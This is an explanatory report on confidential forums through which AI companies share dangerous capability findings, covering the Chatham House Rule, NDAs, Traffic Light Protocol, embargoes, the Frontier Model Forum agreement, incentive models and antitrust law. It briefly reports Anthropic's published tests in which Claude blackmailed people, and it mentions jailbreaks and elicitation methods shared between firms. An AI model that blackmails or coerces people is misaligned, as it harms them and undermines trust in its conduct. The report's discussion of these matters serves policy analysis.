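# Confidential Meetings as Channels for Sharing Dangerous AI Capability Findings

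## What is a confidential convening?

A confidential convening is a meeting or standing forum whose members agree to limit who learns the content of the discussion, the names of the speakers, or both. AI companies, government testing bodies and outside researchers use such meetings to share evidence about what new AI models can do, especially evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon or break into computers. These limits may come from a sentence the chair reads out at the start, a signed contract, or a national secrecy law.

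The two more familiar ways for companies to share such evidence are to publish it, usually in the report that accompanies a new model, or to report it to an authority where a law requires that. A publication reaches everyone, including people who want to misuse the model, and can't be taken back. A legal report goes to an official, who may not reply. Neither works well for a result that the company does not yet understand. In a closed meeting, an engineer can describe an unfinished test, ask whether anyone else has seen the same result, and perhaps learn that it came from a testing mistake another company also made.

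The companies' own account of the difference is in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry-supported non-profit whose members, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have a private agreement to share safety information. Its paper separates three activities that people tend to run together:

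- **Information sharing** is continuous and usually voluntary. It runs in many directions, between companies, researchers and governments, and its purpose is to learn before anything has gone wrong.
- **Incident reporting** starts with an event that meets set criteria. The company notifies a designated authority, usually because a law obliges it to, and the authority gains oversight.
- **Incident response** is the work of containing and repairing the damage in real time. The developer's own technical, legal and security staff lead it.

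A confidential convening is a form of information sharing. It suits near misses and odd signals that fall below any legal threshold. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will say less in a forum if taking part can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. This is plausible, but the group's own members would carry that duty, and a regulator could fairly describe a forum without this trigger as a place to put findings out of regulators' reach.

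### Capability findings and information hazards

A capability finding is evidence that an AI model can do something dangerous. The FMF's agreement covers "capabilities of concern", which are those that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive hacking, and models acting autonomously. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for giving the US government early warning, took a similar list from a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Many experts interviewed for the proposal complained that all such definitions were too vague. Given a vague definition, a company may report everything because it fears liability for silence, which would overwhelm the recipients, or report nothing because it is unsure of its legal protection.

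Capability also differs from propensity, the likelihood that a model will use an ability it has. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats the two as separate things to measure. If a model can plan an attack but refuses every request to do so, the company still has a capability finding.

Such findings are awkward to publish because they can be information hazards, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as risks from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the paper's types matter here. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without specifics. The idea that fission could power a bomb might be enough to guide a well-prepared developer, and sometimes merely demonstrating that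 something is possible makes it more likely that somebody else will manage it. An *attention hazard* arises when someone points at material that is already public. Attackers have to search among countless ways of doing harm, and a list of the defenders' worst fears shortens that search, so a finding can be hazardous to publish even if the underlying information is already on the internet.

Silence can be informative too. If a company has reported on a risk with every model and then abruptly stops, readers may suspect that it is withholding a finding. Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable.

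Bostrom used the term "information hazard" to catalogue ways that true information can cause harm. He expressly left open how common or serious these harms are and how they compare with the benefits of openness. He thought that in many cases the best response was to carry on as if there were no hazard, and he observed that restrictions on information have often served special interests. His catalogue also includes the risk that a competitor learns a firm's trade secrets, so when a company calls a finding an information hazard, it matters whether the harm would fall on the public or on the company.

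### What each rule protects

Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, publishes the best-known rule for confidential meetings. Under the Chatham House Rule, "participants are free to use the information received", but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of any other participant. People often mistake the Rule for a promise of secrecy, but participants can repeat what was said as soon as the meeting ends. The institute introduced the Rule in 1927 to give speakers anonymity, and the present wording dates from 2002, according to an archived encyclopaedia entry, *Chatham House Rule*. The institute invokes the Rule at only a small proportion of its meetings, and most are on the record. When the Rule gives too little protection, the institute can hold a meeting off the record, which under its *Code of conduct* means that nobody may use the information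 for publication.

Two recent AI meetings show how much the Rule allows people to publish. In December 2025, 36 experts, some from AI companies and national AI safety institutes, met in London to discuss serious AI incidents. The organiser transcribed the session, removed the names and published the arguments as The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) similarly summarises a dialogue held in July 2026, including a suggestion from unnamed participants that companies should distinguish what they disclose to the public from what they give to institutions and evaluators. The Rule permitted both publications. If someone at either meeting had described a hazardous method, the Rule would have protected that person's name but allowed others to share the method.

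A non-disclosure agreement (NDA), by contrast, is a contract that covers the content of what is shared and does not hide its source from the parties. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists NDAs among the safeguards that would let outside evaluators work more closely with a model. Evaluators with deep access learn about harmful capabilities, ways round the model's safeguards and weak points in the filters, any of which could help an attacker if leaked.

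An NDA's effect depends largely on how it is drafted. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, shows developers its reports before publication and lets them identify confidential business information for redaction. Developers may not redact results to hide a model's performance, and SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. Without terms like these, a developer could use an NDA to suppress unwelcome results as easily as dangerous ones. One recommendation from the London session was that the law should void NDAs used to stop reports of AI hazards from reaching the authorities.

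Cybersecurity teams use something lighter, a set of colour labels that travel with the information. The current version is FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from an international association of security response teams. It has four labels:

- **TLP:RED** is for the individual recipients only. In a meeting, that means the people present.
- **TLP:AMBER** lets recipients tell colleagues and clients who need to know. The variant AMBER+STRICT cuts out the clients.
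- **TLP:GREEN** allows circulation within a community, though not through public channels.
- **TLP:CLEAR** sets no limit.

Anyone who wants to share material more widely than its label allows must ask the source. If the source of GREEN material does not define "community", recipients are to assume it means the cybersecurity and defence community. An AI company that leaves the term undefined could therefore let a finding reach many more people than it intended. FIRST treats TLP and the Chatham House Rule as separate, although a meeting can use both, and does not intend the labels to affect freedom-of-information law.

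An embargo keeps the whole finding confidential, but only until a set date or event. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* bases its early-warning scheme on this idea, borrowed loosely from how security researchers report software flaws. A finder tells a coordinator, the coordinator passes the serious reports to "defenders" who can act on them, and the public hears later so that defenders have as much time as possible. This makes good sense when there is a flaw to fix. For a model that can help with a weapon, there may be no single fix, and then it is much less clear what should end the embargo.

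Classification is the strictest rule, and a company cannot impose it alone. Under President Obama's 2009 order on classified information, an authorised official must make the decision, the material must fall into a listed category, and its disclosure must be reasonably likely to damage national security. The US government must also own or control the information, or have had it produced. A company's private test results do not meet that last condition by themselves. They come closer once a government runs or commissions the tests, or makes its own assessment. The US government may make such an assessment under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which set up a classified process for designating the models with the most advanced cyber capabilities.

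| Rule | Is the speaker hidden? | Is the content hidden? | What happens to someone who breaks it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatham House Rule | Yes, and so is everyone else present | No | At Chatham House, discipline up to loss of membership. Elsewhere it is up to the host |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Not from the other party | Yes, as far as the contract reaches | A claim for damages or a court order |
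| TLP label | No, unless the source asks for it | Depends on the label: RED stops with the recipients, CLEAR is public | The standard contains no penalty. The source may stop sharing |
| Embargo | No | Yes, until the date | Usually no advance notice next time. A lawsuit if a contract backs the embargo |
| Classification | Not in itself | Yes, from anyone without clearance and a need to know | Loss of clearance or job, and possibly prosecution |

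The Chatham House Rule and TLP, the two rules that a group can adopt within a minute, have the weakest enforcement. Chatham House takes no responsibility for breaches at other people's events. Chatham House (2009) conceded in an older explanation that the Rule depends on people seeing it as "morally binding" when the host has no sanctions.

### One finding, four layers

Suppose that a company is testing a model two months before release. After some weeks of effort with the safeguards off, its staff get the model to plan a hazardous piece of laboratory work well enough to help a newcomer. This finding has at least four parts: that the capability exists, how strong it is, how the staff elicited it, and the outputs themselves. People inside the company will probably talk about "the finding" as a single thing to share or withhold, but its parts call for different rules.

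The best guide to sorting them is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). It divides information from biological tests into what companies should publish, what they should share only within trusted networks such as government agencies and other developers, and what only those directly responsible for the risk should see. The tiers reflect early thinking among the member companies and match the four layers closely but not exactly.

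**Existence.** The FMF would normally have companies publish their main findings at a high level, and it leaves room for a public statement of the overall risk level even when a model crosses a danger threshold. It makes an exception for a result that confirms a specific new threat. Before release, the company probably worries most about being known as the owner of a dangerous model while the safeguards are unfinished. The Chatham House Rule fits only this layer, because participants can repeat and act on "At least one model now in testing can do this" without naming the company. The statement is still an idea hazard, mostly because rival developers learn from it that the capability is possible. Would-be attackers can do little with it until they have access to a model with the same ability.

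**Strength.** Suppose a model scores 60% on a set of expert questions and specialists score 50%. Figures like these can usually go into the public report, and the FMF wants human baselines published with them because a score means little on its own. The score's implications are more sensitive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that researchers often test models on harmless stand-ins because a realistic weapons study could break national security law or an international treaty. Somebody then has to judge how far success on the stand-in carries over to the real task, and which obstacle it removes for an attacker. The FMF keeps that detailed interpretation within trusted networks. TLP:AMBER suits it well because recipients can share it with colleagues who need to know.

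**Elicitation** means the prompts, tools and extra training that brought the capability out, and experts disagree about whether to publish it. Many of those the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) consulted wanted the techniques made public, but others did not. The compromise was to publish generalities, such as the hours spent or the fact that the model had tools, and withhold the rest. If the technique is withheld, another company may test its own model too gently and wrongly conclude that it is safe, but publishing it gives attackers instructions for getting the same help. *The Singapore Consensus* also warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. An NDA between the companies, with the document marked AMBER+STRICT, would let other testing teams learn the technique while keeping it from their customers. If the technique relies on a particular weakness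 in the model's safeguards, an embargo is more suitable. The FMF suggests wider sharing once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a preset time such as 12 months.

The model's actual answers are a clear data hazard, and very few people need to read them. The company needs someone competent to check whether they are correct, which is a good reason for an NDA with named individuals and a RED label. A description is enough for everyone else. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), includes a mock example in which black bars cover the pathogen, the modification and some 600 words of procedure. Readers can still see what kind of question it was and that it was near the middle of the test in difficulty. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company give any omitted details to an independent party, such as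 a government AI security institute, and print that party's statement in the public report.

If the independent party is a government laboratory, the transcripts would still belong to the company, but the laboratory's assessment of them would be a government product that officials could classify. Company staff without clearance would then be unable to read the assessment of their own model.

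## Why do AI companies withhold dangerous findings?

The company with the hazardous laboratory plan could also tell nobody. It might stay quiet because the finding would help attackers, help competitors, lead to lawsuits, attract regulators or damage its reputation, or because preparing a finding for outsiders takes work. The public fully shares only the worry about attackers. A closed forum eases only some of these concerns, so its usefulness depends on which of them is keeping a company quiet.

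### Which motives does a closed forum remove?

Closed forums are most useful against the risk that attackers will learn of a dangerous finding, because few people hear it and the members know who the others are, though the finding could still leak.

Closed meetings also give companies some protection from bad publicity. After Anthropic published tests in which its model Claude blackmailed people, one commenter on the 2025 essay *On closed-door AI safety research* complained that the press had vilified Claude and so punished the only company that openly published such work. Journalists don't attend closed meetings, but there are so few advanced AI companies that members can often guess whose model is being discussed. The chance of publicity can also be a reason to disclose findings. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in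 widely used software. According to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

An industry forum does little to ease concerns about competitors, because they attend it too. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), an interview study of self-driving car companies, found that staff saw safety knowledge as a private competitive edge rather than something for the public good. AI companies react even to rumours. Ding notes that OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. A capability finding is a better clue than a rumour, and although an NDA may stop a rival from copying a document, it can't stop the rival from speeding up its own work in response.

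Telling a forum about a danger doesn't reduce a company's legal liability and may add to it. The disclosure creates witnesses and probably documents, and a court can generally demand both despite a confidentiality agreement. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, meaning legal protection for those who report, because companies may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress what they know. Companies listed on US stock exchanges can also be liable for misleading half-truths in their filings, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that compares AI incidents with company filings, points out. A company will find it harder to defend a bland paragraph about AI risk in its annual report once its executives have told a forum something alarming.

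Whether a forum keeps regulators away depends on its membership and reporting rules. Companies have been careful to avoid firm commitments to share information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks for information sharing because its policy relied on phrases such as "may" and "aim to". A company that expects stricter regulation may also keep a safety technique to itself so that it can comply before its rivals do, and a forum that includes those rivals does not remove that incentive.

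Confidential meetings take somewhat less preparation because nobody has to write a paper, but someone still has to redact the details and get the lawyers' approval. In the self-driving study, sharing datasets was "fraught with politics" even within a single company, because they took so many resources to make.

### When does sharing pay?

Economists studied a similar problem in cybersecurity after the US government encouraged industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), membership bodies through which firms exchange security threats. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that spend money on security and can pass on a fraction of what they learn. Each firm tries to minimise this sum:

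expected cost = P(own spending, what the other firm shares) × L + own spending

P is the probability of a breach, and L is the loss if one happens. The sum includes what the other firm shares but not what the firm itself shares.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, the firms spend 10 and 8 when neither shares. If an outside body makes the first firm share a quarter of its knowledge and the second firm half, they spend about 7 and 6 and are just as secure as before. By the same equations, if the first firm then stops sharing, the second has to spend 8 again. Half of that still benefits the first firm, which can cut its spending to 6. The second firm gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to keep sharing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that enforced sharing lowers total costs, but that firms left to choose will share nothing.

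The model omits commercial rivalry by design, so free-riding alone produces this result. The paper's limited evidence is consistent with it. In a 2002 survey, fewer than 10% of respondents said they notified an ISAC after a security incident, and about 48% said they notified no one.

The argument works only if one firm's knowledge replaces the other's effort. This is a fair description of expensive testing methods, since a company can use a rival's method for eliciting a dangerous ability instead of developing its own. But a company that hears about an alarming result in a rival's model will probably test its own model harder. In the same equations, that reverses the incentive to withhold, provided that the results of the extra tests get back to the firm that shared the warning.

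Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by including customers in their model. Two firms decide how much to share and how much to invest in security, and then set prices. Sharing carries a risk that news of a breach will leak and drive customers away, and the expected loss grows faster the more a firm shares. But when a firm shares security information with its competitor, customers trust the competitor more. The competitor can then raise its price, which lets the sharing firm raise its own. In equilibrium, the firms share some of their information but never all of it. Large firms share more. Surprisingly, so do firms whose products are close substitutes, because they have more to gain from weaker price competition.

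On this model, AI companies would share a lot because they are large and sell similar products, but only if customers find the exchange reassuring. If sharing lowers demand for the other firm's product, the firms share nothing. News that models can help with weapons seems unlikely to reassure anyone. Softer price competition would also draw the attention of antitrust authorities.

Unlike the previous two models, Ding's includes a race to build the next system. A company has evidence of a danger and may have a technical lead. A public warning prompts defenders to act, but dangerous results are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may take the warning as a sign that it is falling behind and speed up. The most advanced companies lose the most from this, so they warn the least. In a numerical example, 18% of advanced companies with a dangerous result publish it, compared with 28% of the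 others, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

Ding then adds a confidential channel for warning defenders, which is less effective than a public warning. The shares of companies that report, publicly or privately, rise to 31% and 33%, the rival accelerates after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold. All the inputs are assumptions, so the direction of these changes matters more than their size. The rival in the model also can't see the confidential channel, so the result supports private reports to software vendors or a government laboratory much more than it supports meetings among competitors.

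### Publish, share or stay silent?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the choice depends on the harm a finding could do. Suppose publishing the finding reaches all defenders, which is worth 100, and all attackers, who then do harm H. Sharing it in a closed forum reaches 60% of the defenders and has a 15% chance of leaking. Telling no one is worth 0.

- Publish: 100 − H
- Closed forum: 60 − 0.15H
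- Silence: 0

The forum beats publishing when H is above about 47 (40 divided by 0.85) and beats silence when H is below 400.

| Harm if attackers learn of the finding | Publish | Closed forum | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **80** | 57 | 0 |
| 200 | −100 | **30** | 0 |
| 500 | −400 | −15 | **0** |

The upper limit is very sensitive to the probability of a leak. If it doubles to 0.3, silence becomes the best choice at 200 instead of 400.

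These scores are for society as a whole. Suppose H = 200, the company receives only a tenth of society's gains and losses, and using the forum lowers the company's own score by 5 through staff time, legal risk and lost advantage. Sharing is then worth 3 − 5 = −2 to the company, so it stays silent. Society would have gained 25, even after subtracting the company's loss of 5. If better rules brought that loss below 3, the company would share.

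A forum can also attract findings that ought to be public. At H = 20, society does best if the company publishes. But if publishing lowers the company's payoff by 6 and the forum lowers it by only 2, the company ends up with 2 from publishing and 3.7 from the forum, so it will choose the forum.

Rediscovery is probably the most important factor the calculation leaves out. Scoring silence at 0 assumes that attackers won't find the same thing themselves. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) argues that AI agents can now discover the same software flaw cheaply and independently, which shrinks the head start that private disclosure gives defenders. If attackers have an even chance of rediscovering the finding, silence scores −0.5H, and the range in which the forum is best moves from 47–400 to roughly 94–800. Secrecy then protects less, so both publishing and sharing improve relative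 to silence. The paper goes further and proposes giving defenders the new model itself before anyone else gets it. Mozilla, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser before the model's public release.

The simple version also leaves out the rival's reaction and the fact that a leak would alert the remaining defenders as well as the attackers. It uses a known value for H, but in practice each company has to guess H, and the guesses will differ.

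### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five companies hold the same finding, and publishing it would do more harm than good. If each company independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵, or about 41%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic company decides for everyone, even if no company is selfish or especially careless. The larger the group, the more optimistic that company is likely to be.

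Companies could use a closed forum to discuss a finding before acting on it. Bostrom and colleagues recommend pooling data and reasoning as a first line of defence, but they note that disclosing the information may itself be the disputed act, and that well-informed people often still disagree. A majority vote would settle the matter. If the five companies in the example voted, and their errors were still independent, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

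But the errors of five AI companies are correlated, because the companies fear the same lawsuits and headlines and, after an afternoon together, have heard the same arguments. If they all make the same mistake, a vote is no better than one company's judgement. Requiring everyone's consent creates a different problem. When publication would be right, and each of the five has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 41% chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues describe this problem, the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

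They also concede that deferring to the group makes things worse if the group already leans against acting. Their model assumes that people care only about the common good, but AI companies have several private reasons to keep quiet. I therefore expect joint deliberation among companies to prevent some reckless publications, but also to lead companies to withhold some findings they should disclose.

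 The paper discusses giving a vote to everyone the decision affects, which would bring in people without those private reasons.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* rejects the starting point, arguing that unilateral action usually turns out well. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Their principle would apparently have required him to keep the papers secret, but they reply that people may remember successful unilateral acts better than failed ones.

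### The 2025 debate on closed-door safety research

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much AI companies withhold. *On closed-door AI safety research* gathered accounts from current and former staff and used the term "safety hoarding" for keeping important safety work private for commercial reasons.

Accounts from current and former OpenAI staff conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research relevant to existential risk was published, though he acknowledged that an average colleague might feel more pressure than he did. Steven Adler, another former employee, remembered pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. This matters for capability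 findings, which very often identify a problem without a solution.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind made "strategic" papers on generative AI wait six months before publication, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish (relayed in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). Two Anthropic researchers described a freer policy, in which teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

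According to the essay, hoarding probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Busy teams don't have time to write everything up, and many useful improvements are too small or routine for a paper. The essay also accepts secrecy in some cases, such as for methods of getting round the safeguards of a model already on the market, or for early results that could cause a false alarm. But it argues that secrecy also leads several companies to repeat the same work, and that one of them might release a model that a competitor's unpublished technique would have made safer.

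This evidence is all anecdotal, and most of it concerns research papers and safety techniques. It shows that commercial and reputational pressure on publication exists in at least some companies, but not how often companies have withheld evidence that their models were dangerous.

Withholding findings may also make it harder for a company to recruit and keep researchers. Fortune (2026) cited figures from the research firm Zeki showing that DeepMind was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly 12, and that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. The timing alone is weak evidence that the rules caused the decline, since rivals were also recruiting hard. Anthropic hired 25% of those who left, the largest share.

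The essay presented the Frontier Model Forum as the main hope for a trusted go-between for work that companies would not publish. One commenter replied that some industry groups are powerful and others are cheap publicity, and asked how many staff the Forum had, whom they answered to and what its workshops had achieved.

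## How do AI companies share findings with each other?

The best-documented private channel between AI companies runs through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 with a mandate to set up trusted ways for companies, governments and other interested groups to share safety information. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025, all six signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement after their technical experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out its scope.

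According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) first held briefings on work its members had already published, such as Anthropic's research on jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) and OpenAI's threat reports. The FMF made sure the right researchers at the other companies heard about this work. The information-sharing agreement lets members exchange material they would not publish.

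### What the agreement allows

Members can share three kinds of information. *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as a new jailbreak or a way to poison its training data. *Threats* are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, and members can include details of who is behind them. *Capabilities of concern* covers capability findings. The FMF keeps the scope narrow so that the teams working on these risks get information they can use.

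The company with the hazardous laboratory plan could therefore tell the other five members about it. Those members could use the information only for the nine purposes that the Frontier Model Forum listed in May 2026.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve threat detection and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust training to close known safety gaps, for example with synthetic data |
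| Incident response | Prepare procedures for specific threats in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design safety tests and practice attacks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research that supports responsible development and independent testing |
| Safety guidance development | Write internal safety policies and compliance procedures |
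| Monitoring and detection systems | Spot odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair weaknesses in its own systems |

These limits seem designed to keep members willing to share and to avoid antitrust violations. A company would soon stop sharing if rivals could use its findings to improve their own products, and members could face an antitrust case if the conversation drifted from safety into prices or release plans. The FMF describes the channel as protecting intellectual property and ensuring antitrust compliance, which fits this reading.

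A limit on product use is hard to enforce, though. Suppose the company explains how its staff got the model to produce the laboratory plan. Another member may use the technique to test its own model, but a technique that brings out more of a model's abilities in a test will often do the same in a product. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a research team meant to use it for testing or for a product, and researchers can't forget what they have read. The limits also don't prevent the reaction in Ding's model, where a rival speeds up merely because it learns of a danger elsewhere.

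The nine uses do not include warning a regulator or the public. The Frontier Model Forum told a US government workshop in May 2026 that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting, so any legal duty to report stays with the individual company.

### What the first year produced

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this supported their efforts to make their models safer. The FMF also used the agreement to develop guidance on "dual-use prompts" and datasets for testing how models answer them. These prompts are questions in biology and cybersecurity that a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. In May the FMF added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

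Most of these examples concern safeguards and ways to bypass them. The FMF reported that members had shared the information the agreement covers, which includes dangerous capabilities, but it gave no example of a capability finding. This is roughly what one would expect, because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so they all benefit from hearing about it without any one company being singled out. But rivals may learn from a capability finding how advanced a company's unreleased model is.

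The FMF has not published the text of the agreement, the number of exchanges, or any case in which a capability finding changed a decision, such as by delaying a release. Its *Publications* page listed no second progress update as of September 2026. It is reasonable to withhold detailed cases, which could themselves be information hazards. But a yearly count of exchanges in each category would be of little use to an attacker, as would, probably, a redacted agreement. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the channel carries a serious warning every week or a few files of jailbreaks a year.

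The FMF plans to run a voluntary pilot with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced AI. The six members don't include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer, so warnings sent through the channel don't currently reach several companies that might need them. Admitting those companies would make leaks more likely and would probably make existing members more guarded. The FMF is also exploring ways to share information with governments and wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to release publicly.

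### How outsiders score the companies

Two studies from 2025 partly check the companies' own account. The first, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), examines promises that AI companies made from July 2023 onwards, including a commitment to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. It breaks the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed about 76% of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements by discussion.

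| Information-sharing indicator | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 (56.3%) |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| The forum shares information on risks | 7 of 16 (43.8%) |

Every company earned a perfect score for belonging to a forum by joining the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a large group run by a government agency. The researchers could not establish that members shared information about risks there, so the score is weak evidence that companies share findings. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing with government, because they had agreed to let the institute test their models.

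FMF members averaged 74% across all the White House commitments, compared with 41% for the other companies. The FMF shouldn't get credit for the whole difference, because its members include some of the richest AI companies, all six were in the first group to sign the commitments, and FMF membership largely determined which companies got the point for sharing information on risks. The evidence also ends three months before the members signed their agreement, so it can't show whether the agreement changed anything.

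The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* instead scored 12 companies' written plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 weighted criteria, based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Companies did better on transparency about their test results, where Anthropic scored 77% and OpenAI and Microsoft 64% each. Microsoft earned its score partly because it appeared willing to share details of its safeguards with the FMF. Google DeepMind scored 43% because it merely aimed to inform governments when a dangerous model posed a material risk to public safety, and did not promise to publish its results. All 12 companies scored zero on promising that outside evaluators could write their reports independently and without suppression.

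Both methods are poorly suited to measuring confidential sharing. Wang and colleagues would give a company no credit for quietly warning every rival if it never disclosed the warnings, but would give it a point for joining a consortium where it might say nothing. Companies may also do more or less than their written policies promise. As a fairly easy remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they have done to meet it.

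### Is sharing about distillation a safety measure?

The most specific public account of the channel in use is Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026). It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the three companies were using the FMF to share information about Chinese competitors distilling their models in breach of their terms of service. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, but a competitor can also put huge numbers of questions to someone else's model and train on the answers.

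There is a safety argument for the practice. *Adversarial Distillation*, from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), warns that a copier can reproduce a model's main capabilities without its safety measures. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, given to a congressional committee in June 2026, the FMF's executive director argued that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their own AI, which state-linked hackers could then use against the United States (Meserole, 2026). If a developer openly released a copied model, criminals could use it without safeguards to stop them. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, similarly stresses that some copied models could have military applications.

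But distillation also lets a competitor offer a similar product without paying for all the research behind it, and the companies would want to stop that even if the model were harmless. Copying a model's skill at drafting contracts mainly threatens revenue, while copying its skill at breaking into computers is a security problem. Either could breach the terms of service, and either could fall under the FMF's category of "threats", which covers unauthorised access to a model whether or not the model is dangerous.

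The sharing probably serves both safety and commercial protection, and the commercial interest helps explain why it happened. Each company gains from catching a copier and can report one without revealing much about its unreleased work. Sharing a capability finding usually offers neither advantage. The distillation case shows that fierce competitors can use the channel against a common opponent, but it is weak evidence that they would use it to report a danger in their own models.

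### Why does antitrust law get in the way?

The companies were unsure how much they could lawfully tell each other even about distillation, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, which cited Bloomberg's report. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law, and said this would be especially valuable for distillation.

The main US antitrust law is the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Exchanging information is not illegal in itself, but it can help rivals coordinate, and a court may treat it as evidence that they did.

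Suppose a company tells the others that its next model can plan hazardous laboratory work, so it has postponed the release by three months. The capability is safety information, but the delay is commercially valuable, because rivals who know about it can keep their prices up or take longer over their own models. If they all then postponed their releases, a customer could argue that they had agreed to do so. The company would take less legal risk if it described the capability, left out the release date and let each of the others decide alone what to do. This legal risk makes it hard for a forum to do more than share warnings. For example, Bostrom and colleagues discuss majority voting as a cure for the unilateralist's curse, but it would be legally risky for companies to vote on whether to hold back a model.

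There is little official guidance on how antitrust law applies to collaboration between competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, issued guidelines on the subject in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. They had already withdrawn older documents describing "safety zones" of conduct that they were unlikely to challenge. The American Action Forum explains that those documents were written for health care but that companies in many industries relied on them. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on possible new guidance, and later extended the deadline to 21 May. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, asked for safe harbours for collaboration on AI safety and cybersecurity.

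No antitrust exemption specifically covers AI safety, but companies have some protection already:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, to which the Mercatus Center pointed in its own comments, guarantees that courts will judge joint research by the rule of reason. Partners who notify the government of their venture generally risk paying only actual damages, instead of three times as much.
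- A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. The FTC can issue advisory opinions.
- Congress created an antitrust exemption in 2015 for exchanging information on cyber threats, though it would not obviously cover a finding about biology.

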